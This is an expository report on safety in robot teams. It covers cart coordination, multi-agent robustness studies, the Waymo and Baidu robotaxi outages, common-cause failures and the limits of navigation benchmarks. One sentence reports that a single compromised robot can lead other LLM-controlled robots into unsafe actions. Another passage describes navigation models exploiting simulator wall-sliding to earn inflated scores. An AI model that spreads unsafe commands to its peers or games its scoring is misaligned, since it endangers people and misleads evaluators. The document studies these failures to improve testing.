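NavTrust and LIBERO-Plus each test one robot at a time, so they can't reveal problems that arise between robots. A robot may have to work with a partner that behaves unlike any it met in training. Several robots may each drive safely and still block one another. One robot's mistake may affect the others through a message it sends or an object it moves, and robots that share software or a network connection may all fail at once. People who want separate safety research on teams argue that improving each robot individually would not solve these problems.

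### Learning alongside another learner

Suppose two carts learn by trial and error to pass each other in a corridor. They can pass if each keeps to its own right or each keeps to its own left, but otherwise they block each other. One hospital trains a pair that settles on the right, and another trains a pair that settles on the left. If a third hospital buys one cart from each pair, the two will block each other every time, although neither is broken and a test with its usual partner would show nothing wrong.

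Settling on a side is itself difficult when both carts are learning. Cart A has to learn what usually happens after each of its own actions, and that depends on cart B:

$$P_A(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_B} \pi_B(a_B \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_B)$$

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and a_A and a_B are the two carts' actions. P gives the chance of each outcome once both have acted, and π_B is B's policy, the chance that it picks each action. The corridor never changes, so P stays the same. But π_B changes whenever B learns, so P_A changes too, and A has learned from a partner that no longer behaves the same way.

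For example, suppose that in the first week A keeps right 70% of the time and B keeps left 70% of the time. They get past each other in 42% of their meetings. At the end of each week, each cart switches to the side that would have worked best against the other's recent behaviour. A switches to the left because B mostly kept left, and B switches to the right because A mostly kept right. In the second week they never get past each other. They both switch again and fail every time in the third week too, although each switch was the best response to the previous week's data. Real learning algorithms change more gradually and include some randomness, which usually breaks this kind of cycle, but each cart's behaviour still changes while the other is learning from it.

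Designers often add to the difficulty by giving the whole team one score. If three carts deliver on time and the fourth blocks the lift, all four get the same low score, and the three that delivered may unlearn what they did right. A common remedy is a centralised critic, an extra network that sees the whole team's situation during training and estimates how well the team is doing. The carts don't need it once they start work.

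### Disturbing trained teams

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measures how well teams of cooperating agents cope when something goes wrong. Of its 18 tasks, six involve robot hands, six involve swarms of small drones, three involve traffic lights and three involve voltage control in a power grid. All run in simulation, though the researchers chose simulators that closely follow physical robots or real traffic and grid data. Only the drone tasks involve navigation.

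The teams trained without disturbances, and then faced 13 kinds:

- Six disturbed what the agents observed. Either every agent got slightly wrong observations or one agent got more seriously wrong ones, and the errors were random, chosen to do immediate damage, or produced by an attacker that had itself learned from experience.
- Six disturbed the agents' actions in the same pattern, with a bad policy getting a 10% weight in every agent's actions or 20% in one agent's.
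- One changed the physics, such as an object's mass, and counted the worst of 50 variations.

The researchers also removed each disturbance and started a new run from the state it had left the team in. They call performance in this second test resilience. In a hospital, the starting state could be four carts jammed around a lift after a sensor fault that has since ended. A team might cope with the fault and still be unable to clear the jam.

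Including the undisturbed test, there were 27 tests. With 34 training set-ups and five repeats of each, the total was 82,620 experiments and about 230,000 hours of graphics-card time. Each trained team took all 27 tests, so there were far fewer than 82,620 separate teams.

The teams that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to cope best with mild disturbances. This link weakened as the disturbances became more severe, so cooperation in normal conditions was a poor predictor of how well a team would handle severe ones. How well a team coped with wrong observations was also a poor predictor of how well it coped with wrong actions.

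The most important finding here comes from Li, Mao and colleagues, who report that robustness to a small disturbance of every agent did not carry over to a larger disturbance of one. They connect this with an earlier training method, M3DDPG, whose agents learned to handle small errors across the team but failed when one agent went badly wrong. If this holds for delivery carts, a hospital that tests its fleet in dim light, which affects every cart a little, won't learn from that test what happens when one cart's camera breaks.

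The evidence for that finding is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The difference is only just statistically significant (p < .05). The test also appears to use 144 correlations, although 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, so it may count pairs twice and overstate the certainty. The separation between kinds of disturbance (observations, actions and physics) has much stronger support.

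Developers often give every agent in a team the same network, which speeds up learning because the agents learn from one another's experience. Across these tasks, sharing a network tended to reduce cooperation, robustness and resilience. One likely reason is that some agents, such as traffic lights at different junctions, need different strategies. Li, Mao and colleagues still recommend sharing when the agents are alike, as four identical carts would be.

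Ordinary adjustments to training also produced large gains. The best settings for each task raised cooperation by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These settings were chosen with the same measures that were used to report the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. But the same settings also helped a training method designed for robustness, which suggests that part of the fragility of learned teams comes from careless tuning rather than from teamwork itself.

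### Planning with a partner

Robots that plan in language can also face unfamiliar partners. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a person in 60 simulated houses. A typical instruction is to clear the candles from the dining table before bringing the plates. Some tasks include steps only the person can do, such as washing dishes.

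A language model, Llama 3.1, chose the robot's next step from a short list of actions such as "navigate", "pick" and "place". In the automated tests, another copy of the model played the person. The researchers also recruited 129 people, who steered characters through the same simulator.

| Who does the task | Success rate | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model-controlled agent | 73% | 2,519 |
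| Two agents, one model planning for both | 74% | 2,298 |
| Two agents, each with its own model | 73% | 3,295 |
| The same two, with learned robot skills | 57% | 6,495 |
| The same two, with learned skills and realistic perception | 30% | 12,491 |
| One person | 93% | 3,047 |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 |
| A person with a robot (large model) | 91% | 4,268 |
| A person with a robot (small model trained on these tasks) | 92% | 3,443 |

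Two people finished 22% faster than one, but two separately planned agents took 31% longer than one agent. They tracked each other poorly and often repeated work or did things the task didn't need. Using a single model to plan for both removed the delay. Real people were also slower with the robot than without it, by 40% with the large model and 13% with the small one.

Poor teamwork explains little of the gap that Chang and colleagues emphasise between the models, which succeeded in 30% of tasks, and people, who succeeded in 93%. Adding a second agent with its own planner left the success rate at 73%. Success fell to 57% when the robot had to use learned skills, which sometimes fail to pick things up, and to 30% when it also had to recognise objects from its own cameras. Poor coordination wasted time in these tests, but tasks failed because of poor perception and unreliable manipulation.

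The results also show a partner mismatch. The robot did about 60% of the work with the simulated person but only 16% or 26% with real people, depending on the model, so the simulation overstated how useful the robot was. The drop was partly due to speed, since a person keeps moving while the model computes, and the small model, which was 8.6 times faster, did more of the work. The simulation also made the pair look less reliable than it was, because real people rescued tasks by adapting to the robot's mistakes and the simulated person couldn't.

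Llama 3.1 is from 2024, and current language models may well coordinate better. The experiment also measured efficiency and completion rather than safety. A slow kitchen helper isn't dangerous, but two carts could be dangerous if they wrongly predict each other's movements at a junction.

### Careful cars in a queue

In Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital simulation, carts that shared a lift made one another's deliveries late. A much larger example occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city and its traffic lights went dark.

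*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. In one day during a power outage, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many requests came at once that staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

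It is cautious for one car to ask for confirmation, but a fleet of cars can send more requests than the remote staff can answer. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. At 8 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. At 12 a minute, the backlog grows by 2 every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the newest request will take six minutes to answer. Demand has risen by only half, and every car is following the same rule as before. If the waiting cars block junctions, they also slow everyone else down.

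Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report published in Cyprus Mail, put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or roughly 36 for each person on duty. A staff that size can easily handle occasional requests for help, but would be overwhelmed if hundreds of cars needed it at once.

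Many of Waymo's cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to company data that officials cited in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. But it had only a little over 800 vehicles in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. A summary of the hearing from SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a count of stoppages rather than separate vehicles.

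According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the stalled cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services.

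Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A remote worker who answers requests in the order they arrive could spend several minutes on a car that other cars are still blocking.

Accounts differ on how much the queue was to blame. CBS News reports that mobile networks also failed, so some cars lost contact with the company. Waymo attributes most of the city's gridlock to the dark traffic signals, which held up human drivers too. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no obvious software failure in the cars. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the incident an "operational management failure" and reports his view that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars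 had trouble. On any of these accounts, a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well.

Waymo has since changed its software to tell cars about regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. The congestion seems to have continued. After gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, the mayor asked California that month for new rules on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

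### Mistakes that travel

Robots share what they see, which lets a mistake spread. Suppose cart A looks down a corridor through a glass door and reports that the way is clear. Cart B passes the report on, and cart C receives it from both. Each cart's camera is right 90% of the time, and C starts with no idea whether the corridor is clear. One report makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is. If C takes the two reports as separate observations, it multiplies the odds:

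$$9 \times 9 = 81 \text{ to } 1, \quad \text{or about } 98.8\%$$

But the reports all came from one camera, so the true figure is still 90%. C calculates a 1.2% chance of meeting an obstacle when the chance is 10%, and may drive faster than it should. No cart sent a false report, and every message arrived intact. Methods such as W-MSR, which discard extreme values, wouldn't help, because the reports agree. Engineers can prevent this particular error by labelling each report with the camera it came from.

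When robots communicate in natural language, their messages are more flexible but harder to check. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in simulation that one compromised robot could lead the others in a team controlled by language models into unsafe actions.

Robots can also pass on mistakes without exchanging any messages. For example, a cart might nudge a laundry trolley aside to get past, leaving it where it hides a side door from the next cart's scanner. If a patient steps out of that door ten minutes later, the second cart's records will show a person appearing suddenly, while the first cart's will show a successful delivery. An investigator would have to compare the two sets of records and have some reason to think of the trolley. The wasted work in PARTNR is a milder example, since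 each agent had to infer what the other had done largely from the state of the house.

Single robots also encounter badly placed trolleys because people move the trolleys, but a fleet can make the same harmless-looking change in every corridor on every round.

### A hundred robots and one fault

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many machines fail together because they share software, data or infrastructure. Suppose a company runs 100 robots, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. The failures might be independent, as when wheel bearings wear out, or fully shared, as when a bug stops every robot on the same date.

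| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected robot failures per day | 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one robot fails today | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail today | 0.001¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 0.1% |
| What the company experiences | One broken robot about every 10 days | The whole fleet stopped about once in 1,000 days |

A trial of a single robot can't show whether the robots in a fleet would fail separately or all at once, because the average failure rate is the same. Over 10,000 days, it would record about ten failures in either case. The difference matters because people can usually rescue one robot. A porter can push a broken cart aside, but a hospital doesn't have enough spare porters to move 100 carts at once.

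Most real fleets lie somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often use a fraction β for the share of failures that have a common cause. If p is each robot's daily failure chance, then roughly

$$P(\text{whole fleet stops today}) \approx \beta p$$

With p at 0.1% and β at 10%, the fleet stops about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. One company may find that acceptable, but if 100 companies run such fleets, each with its own shared faults, some fleet stops about every 100 days.

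The nearest real case happened in Wuhan at around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese internet and AI company, began stopping in the road. Police said more than 100 had halted because of a "system malfunction" (*Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, The Standard).

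The failure may not have stopped every car. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, in which case about a tenth of them failed. The Los Angeles Times puts the fleet in the "hundreds", which would make the share larger.

The cause is still uncertain. Neither Baidu nor the government had published one by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a July article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which made the cars stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. An unnamed source in *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, said instead that Baidu's engineers had sent the cars a command to stop so that they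 could collect data. That article puts the number of cars at about 200. It is very unlikely that so many cars broke down independently in one evening, and either explanation would make this a common-cause failure.

If the lost-connection account is right, each car stopped as its designers intended. Stopping makes sense for one car that loses its connection on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a ring road. When a hundred cars stop at once, rescue crews can't reach them all.

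Regulators also froze new robotaxi licences and reviewed the whole industry, not just Baidu. They finished the review in late June. Baidu's service had returned to three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, after about four months, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

When a fleet shares software, a regulator can restrict all of its cars even if most have done nothing wrong. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026 after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The authorities can ban a single human taxi driver who mishandles roadworks, but when a driverless car does so, they have good reason to suspect every car that runs the same program.

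But a fleet-wide stop can also be the safe choice. The day after that report, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and disabled one Waymo car, while another blocked a junction. The company had already reduced its fleet as the storm approached and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). This response was much closer to what Koopman had recommended after the power cut. Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake in every car overnight, which no taxi firm can do with its drivers. Operators can keep some of this benefit and reduce the risk by sending each update to a few cars first, though that wouldn't have helped with a power cut.

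### When people want different things

Even a fleet that never breaks down has to decide whom to serve. Suppose three wards share the same carts. One schedule makes them wait 0, 0 and 12 minutes, and another makes each wait 5 minutes. The first has the lower total, 12 minutes against 15, so a fleet that minimises total waiting will choose it every day, and the same ward will always wait. Its patients might reasonably prefer the second schedule. Both schedules avoid collisions, and a better camera wouldn't help the fleet choose between them.

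A single robot with one owner can ask that owner what to do. When several robots serve different users, each can do what its own user wants and still conflict with the others. If one hospital cart works for the pharmacy and another for the operating theatres, both may need the lift at the same time, and someone has to decide in advance which one gets it. Averaging the users' wishes doesn't always work. If the pharmacy wants a cart to wait on the left of a doorway and the theatres want it on the right, the average position would block the doorway.

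In San Francisco, paying passengers, the robotaxi company and the fire crews stuck behind its cars wanted different things from the same streets. City officials bore much of the burden of the December stoppage, but state agencies issue the permits. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and "least empowered" people in the field, and argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the industry. More careful training cannot determine the aligned behaviour for a robotaxi there, because that depends on whose wishes count.

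Hospitals already decide who gets the lift first, and cities already give ambulances priority. Engineers can program robots to follow those decisions, so this argument for new technical research is weaker than it may seem. The hard cases are those no existing rule covers. In a busy building, staff settle many of them with a glance or a quick word, which robots can't yet do reliably.

### Whether better perception would be enough

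Sceptics reply that most of these failures would disappear if robots saw the world accurately and engineers used the multi-agent tools they already have. PARTNR gives them some good evidence. Success fell sharply when the agents had to use learned skills and realistic perception, and hardly at all when they had to coordinate. When a shared planner was told where everything was, its steps fell from 2,298 to 1,347, about the same saving as switching from separate planners to a shared one. Older fields offer priority rules for deadlock and filters for Byzantine robots, and Li, Mao and colleagues made learned teams considerably more robust just by adjusting their training.

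Much of the San Francisco stoppage could also be addressed by ordinary engineering and management, such as a better way of sorting requests, more staff on call and an earlier decision to suspend the service. Backup systems are an old idea too, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, Cyprus Mail reports.

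The reply is strongest for congestion and for mistakes that spread through a shared map. It is weaker for partner mismatch, because a cart can detect another cart approaching and still be unable to predict which side it will take. It doesn't work for common-cause failure, because better perception makes each robot fail less often but doesn't make the remaining failures independent. If every car uses the same excellent vision system, a rare scene that makes one car fail will make the others fail too.

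A fairly simple experiment could show how much the team itself adds. Suppose four carts each fail on 2% of rounds when working alone. If working together changes nothing and their failures are independent, at least one should fail on

$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%$$

of joint rounds. Researchers could give the carts near-perfect position data and a standard traffic planner, then run them together. If at least one failed on about 7.8% of rounds, the sceptics would be right about congestion and passed-on errors, at least in that building. If it was 15%, about half of the bad rounds would come from the carts' effects on one another. The researchers would also have to count how many carts failed together, because shared faults lower the number of bad rounds while making the worst ones much worse.

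The carts would also need to be tested with unfamiliar partners, including carts from other developers and staff who had never worked with a robot. PARTNR's results changed a good deal when real people replaced the simulated person.

To test for failures with a common cause, testers would have to break something that the whole fleet relies on. According to 凤凰网, China's draft national standard for automated driving, finished in June 2026, would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance by itself. On a closed road with moving traffic, a tester could cut the connection to every car in a trial fleet at once and count how many reach a safe place to stop.

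## Why test scores say little about safety

A tester who disconnects a whole fleet of cars must still choose what to record. If the only score is how many cars eventually arrive, a car that stops dead in the middle lane scores no worse than one that pulls over first. One explanation for the lag in safety research is that this kind of measurement holds it back. Developers improve whatever their benchmarks score. If the score leaves out harm, a gentler robot scores no higher, and a researcher with a good safety method has no accepted way to show that it works.

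### Two journeys with the same score

Imagine two hospital carts that each meet a patient on the way to the laboratory.

| | Cart 1 | Cart 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 20 m | 20 m |
| Distance driven | 25 m | 25 m |
| Arrived? | yes | yes |
| Closest distance to the patient | 0 m (it brushed her arm) | 0.9 m |
| Speed at that moment | 1.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| SPL | 20/25 = 0.8 | 20/25 = 0.8 |

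SPL depends only on whether the cart arrives and on the two distances, so these journeys get the same score. The worse journey can even score higher, as it would have if Cart 1 had cut closer still and driven only 22 metres, for a score of 0.91. Waiting for the patient to pass doesn't lower a cart's score, because it adds no distance.

Published results contain similar pairs of models. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often language-following models hit obstacles in simulation. Two of the models, NaVid and JanusVLN, had SPLs of 23.2% and 23.4%, but in an average run NaVid made about 18 contacts per 100 steps and JanusVLN made about 55. The study didn't control every difference between the two models, so this isn't a careful ranking, but a reader who saw only the SPL scores would think they behaved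 alike.

Some tests leave out collisions on purpose. *GSplatVNM* (2025) reports SPL for robots that look for the place shown in a photograph. Its simulator keeps the robot inside the drivable area, on the assumption that a separate system avoids collisions. This is a sensible way to study route-finding, but the score should not be used as evidence about the whole robot.

### Robots that slid along walls

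A simulator can also reward behaviour that would fail on a physical robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) built three obstacle courses out of cardboard boxes in a laboratory and scanned them in 3D. They then ran nine navigation models, both on a small wheeled robot in the real courses and in the simulated copies. The simulator settings were close to those of the Habitat Challenge 2019, a public competition for simulated robots.

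Nearly all of the nine models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 means real scores rise in step with simulated ones and 0 means no linear relationship. For success weighted by path length (SPL), the correlation was 0.60. The simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

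Part of the explanation was a trick the models had learned:

1. The robot touches a wall and commands another 0.25 metres forward.
2. The simulator doesn't stop it, but slides it along the wall towards the next open space.
3. The scoring software measures the straight line from the old position to the new one, even if that line cuts through a corner of the wall.

A physical robot's bumper stops it at a wall, but simulators commonly allowed robots to slide along the wall instead. Sliding was a common default because it makes simulated characters easier for people to control. It let the models get around obstacles without steering properly, and some of their routes were shorter than the shortest possible route.

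Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random error, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for SPL. They picked this setting as the best of 22 using the same nine models and the same room, so these figures are probably somewhat inflated. Deleting just 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces reduced the correlation by 23%.

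Even the improved test allowed up to 40 collisions in a run, a limit meant to protect the robot from damage, so a robot could hit boxes dozens of times and still count as successful. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted the same limit.

### What simulation predicts about navigation now

He et al. report that current simulators for language-following robots may still let a robot slide along an obstacle when it is commanded to drive into it. When they changed only that rule, so that obstacles blocked the robot, the same existing models did worse on the same routes.

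He and colleagues then used the stricter rule for training. Their system, VeSTA, proposes several short paths, tries them in the simulator, and learns to prefer those that make progress without contact. VeSTA made 13 contacts per 100 steps, counted across all runs, compared with 34 for the model it started from, while the success rate went from 51.5% to 53.6%. This supports the measurement view, because the improvement came from scoring contact, which the usual simulator had hidden. They can't rule out that VeSTA reduced contacts partly through extra caution, such as stopping earlier.

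They also tested both models on a four-legged robot in rooms without people. VeSTA reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of 60 runs, and the original model did so in 33, a difference that could be due to chance.

Correlations like the one Kadian and colleagues calculated are harder to find for the newer navigation models. Wang, Xia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the loss of performance between idealised simulators and physical settings was "largely unknown". Wang, Sheng and colleagues measured a large drop for one model, but that doesn't show whether a model that beats another in simulation also beats it in physical settings.

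A simulator can rank systems correctly without showing how much their real-world performance will differ. In the 2022 comparison in six real homes, the simulator ranked all three systems in the right order, but it scored the end-to-end network only one point below the classical pipeline. In the homes, the network failed in about three-quarters of its runs, while the pipeline performed well.

*Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's success rate on a physical wheeled robot was 31 percentage points higher after training in simulation than after training on real-world data. This is some evidence that simulation is useful for training, but it doesn't establish that test scores in simulation match performance in the real world.

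### Simulated tests of robot arms

The evidence for arms is better. SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests, takes models trained on recordings of physical robots and runs them in simulation. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains, the aim is to preserve which models do better and which disturbances hurt them. An ordinary correlation can be unstable when the models have similar real scores, so SIMPLER also uses the mean maximum rank violation:

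$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, v_{ij}$$

Here N is the number of models, and v_ij is the gap between the real success rates of models i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. If three models succeed in 40%, 60% and 65% of real runs and in 50%, 70% and 60% of simulated ones, the simulator swaps the best two. Their real scores are only 5 points apart, so the violation is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 3.3 points. Swapping two models with very different real scores would produce a much larger violation.

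Several recent papers compare how well robot arms succeed in simulation and in reality. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) used results from 752 real attempts to pick up objects. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation, and *X2Real* (2026) tested a model trained without simulated data. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares its own results with a baseline from IsaacLab, an existing simulator.

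| Task | Source | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Putting blocks in a bowl, packing fruit | *DREAM* | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Picking up objects | *MolmoSpaces* | 0.96 |
| General handling tasks | *X2Real* | 0.96 |
| The same, plus three precision tasks | *X2Real* | 0.74 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, in IsaacLab | *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* | 0.65 |
| Routing a rope, in IsaacLab | *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* | 0.24 |

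The highest figures need some caution because *DREAM* compared only three models, and three points can easily fall near a line. The simulated success rates were also less accurate than the rankings. In *DREAM*, they were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, while the learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave scores slightly above the real ones. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) calls a full comparison with reality very difficult and reports a check on a single task, moving a carrot to a plate. Still, for picking up ordinary objects, a researcher can use simulation to choose between two models with reasonable confidence.

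Simulation predicts real results less well when contact is delicate, as with ropes and precision tasks. In *X2Real*, the model put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and 0% of simulated ones. Another task had fairly similar success rates, 100% in reality and 80% in simulation, but the arm moved differently in the two settings. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how hard the gripper pressed on the table, and not just whether the task got done.

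All the correlations in the table concern success, so they don't establish that a simulator models force or damage accurately. Fan and colleagues warned that their simulator might misjudge brief impacts. Kim and colleagues list excessive force, jamming and damage among the hazards of manipulation, and count a gain in capability or reliability as safety evidence only if it is explicitly linked to reducing a hazard.

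Navigation should be easier to score in this respect, because even a simple count of a cart's contacts is informative, as the results from He and colleagues show. The difficulty in measuring cart safety mainly involves people.

### Why people are hard to simulate

Some simulators make pedestrians follow a script, and others replay the recorded movements of people in real places. A recording preserves natural walking speeds and turns, but the people in it can't respond to the simulated robot. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) points out that the recorded motion stops being realistic as soon as the robot departs from the original events.

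The resulting errors can make a robot look worse or better than it is. If a cart edges towards a recorded nurse, she walks straight into it, and the test records a collision that a real nurse would have avoided by moving over. If the cart parks where a recorded nurse later turns to speak to a colleague, her movements don't show that a real nurse would have had to squeeze past it.

Other simulators move people according to a formula, often ORCA or the social force model, in which people and obstacles repel one another. An ORCA pedestrian always does half the swerving needed to avoid a collision, so a robot that relies on this can score well, even though real patients may not cooperate. HuNavSim, one of the simulators that Francis and colleagues review, offers indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful and aggressive pedestrians. That variety helps, but a tester still has to guess how common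 each type is on a particular ward.

More scenes won't solve this. *NavArena* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns fixed 3D reconstructions of places into navigation tests, and reports 22.2 million example routes in more than 2,000 scenes. That is plenty for testing whether robots can find their way around furniture, but a fixed reconstruction contains no people who might move out of a robot's way.

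Tests with real people are realistic but nearly impossible to repeat. Researchers can't get the same nurse to come round the same corner in the same hurry for each of five robots. Volunteers also learn from each robot they meet, so the order of the tests can affect the results. Results from small studies that use human ratings vary a lot, and researchers who work with robots every day tend to rate them more leniently than strangers do.

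Francis and colleagues describe several cases in which robots with good collision records around their developers then hit visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. A hospital could be falsely reassured in the same way if it tested a cart only with the team that installed it.

### Measures that researchers should keep apart

Francis and colleagues tried to organize the nearly one hundred measures used in the field. They describe how the field moved from measures of success to measures of quality and then to social measures. The table gives examples of each, mostly from their recommended list.

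| Kind of measure | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the robot did its job | Arrivals, time-outs, failures to get closer to the goal; separate counts of collisions with walls and with people |
| Quality | How well it travelled | SPL, journey time, path length |
| Social | How it affected others | Closest distance to a person, share of the journey spent too close to someone, answers to questionnaires |

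Separate columns would distinguish the two carts that met the patient. Both would have one arrival and an SPL of 0.8, but Cart 1 would also have one collision with a person and a closest distance of zero.

The guidelines recommend that researchers first compute as many standard measures as they can in simulation, to weed out dangerous systems before people encounter them. Once a system is reliable, researchers should test it with people and use questionnaires that other studies have validated. They should state the thresholds behind each measure, since "too close" might mean half a metre in one paper and a metre in another. They should publish the spread of results as well as the average, because a cart that usually stays a metre from people can have a reassuring average even if it hits someone once every hundred journeys.

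Francis and colleagues don't propose a formula for combining these measures into one score, because the right balance depends on the setting. In one of their examples, a hospital robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, and arriving matters more than politeness. They also found no convincing way to show that one measure is better than another. A hospital can therefore follow every guideline and still not know whether a robot cart is safe enough.

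The lack of agreement about which measures everyone must report explains more of the problem than a shortage of measures does. Counting collisions and measuring distances isn't difficult in a simulator, and the guidelines' list of recommended measures has been available since 2023. Yet NavTrust, published in 2026, still bases its scores on success rate and SPL. Wang, Hu and Mu also complain that studies of embodied AI safety use different measures. The shortage is more serious for teams, because the list includes only one measure specific to teamwork, the total time that a group of cooperating agents takes to reach its goals.

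### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Developers usually test each robot in a team with the partners it trained with, so the tests miss mismatches between robots that trained separately. Suppose four developers each train a pair of carts to pass each other in a corridor, and two pairs learn to keep right while two learn to keep left. Each cart gets past its usual partner 98% of the time, so all four developers report a 98% success rate.

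There are six ways to choose two developers and put one cart from each in the corridor. In two of the six, both carts keep to the same side and pass as usual. In the other four, they block each other. The average success rate with an unfamiliar partner is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 98\% + 4 \times 0\%}{6} \approx 33\%$$

Researchers call the familiar kind of test self-play and the mixed kind cross-play. A cross-play test only works if the developers haven't trained or adjusted their robots with the test partners. It should also record near misses, because two carts that eventually get past each other may have scraped the wall on the way.

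The result depends heavily on who supplies the partners. If three of the four developers had chosen the right-hand side, half of the mixed pairs would work and the average would be 49%, even though no cart had improved. A hospital would learn more from the full grid of results than from the average, and more still if the partners included slow carts, faulty carts and people.

### Deciding which robot caused a failure

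When a team fails, a natural way to work out what to repair is to rerun the failure in simulation with one robot behaving well and see whether the outcome changes. This works if one robot was at fault, but it can produce strange results if two were. The table shows two invented incidents in which carts A and B both behave badly. In the first, they collide at a junction because A was speeding and B failed to give way. In the second, they block a fire exit because each had parked in front of it.

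| Carts that behave well in the rerun | Collision at the junction? | Exit blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | yes | yes |
| Only A | no | yes |
| Only B | no | yes |
| Both | no | no |

The method assigns each cart full responsibility for the collision, because correcting either one prevents it, but assigns neither any responsibility for the blocked exit, because correcting just one leaves it blocked.

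The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this. To calculate it, investigators correct the robots one after another, in every possible order, and assign each robot blame according to the average difference its correction makes. In both incidents, A and B each get half the blame. But the calculation requires a result for every combination of corrected and uncorrected robots, which means 16 reruns for four robots and 1,024 for ten, or more if chance affects the outcome. It also requires a definition of good behaviour for each robot and a simulator that reproduces the incident. If the incident involved a patient, the simulator must include one who reacts believably.

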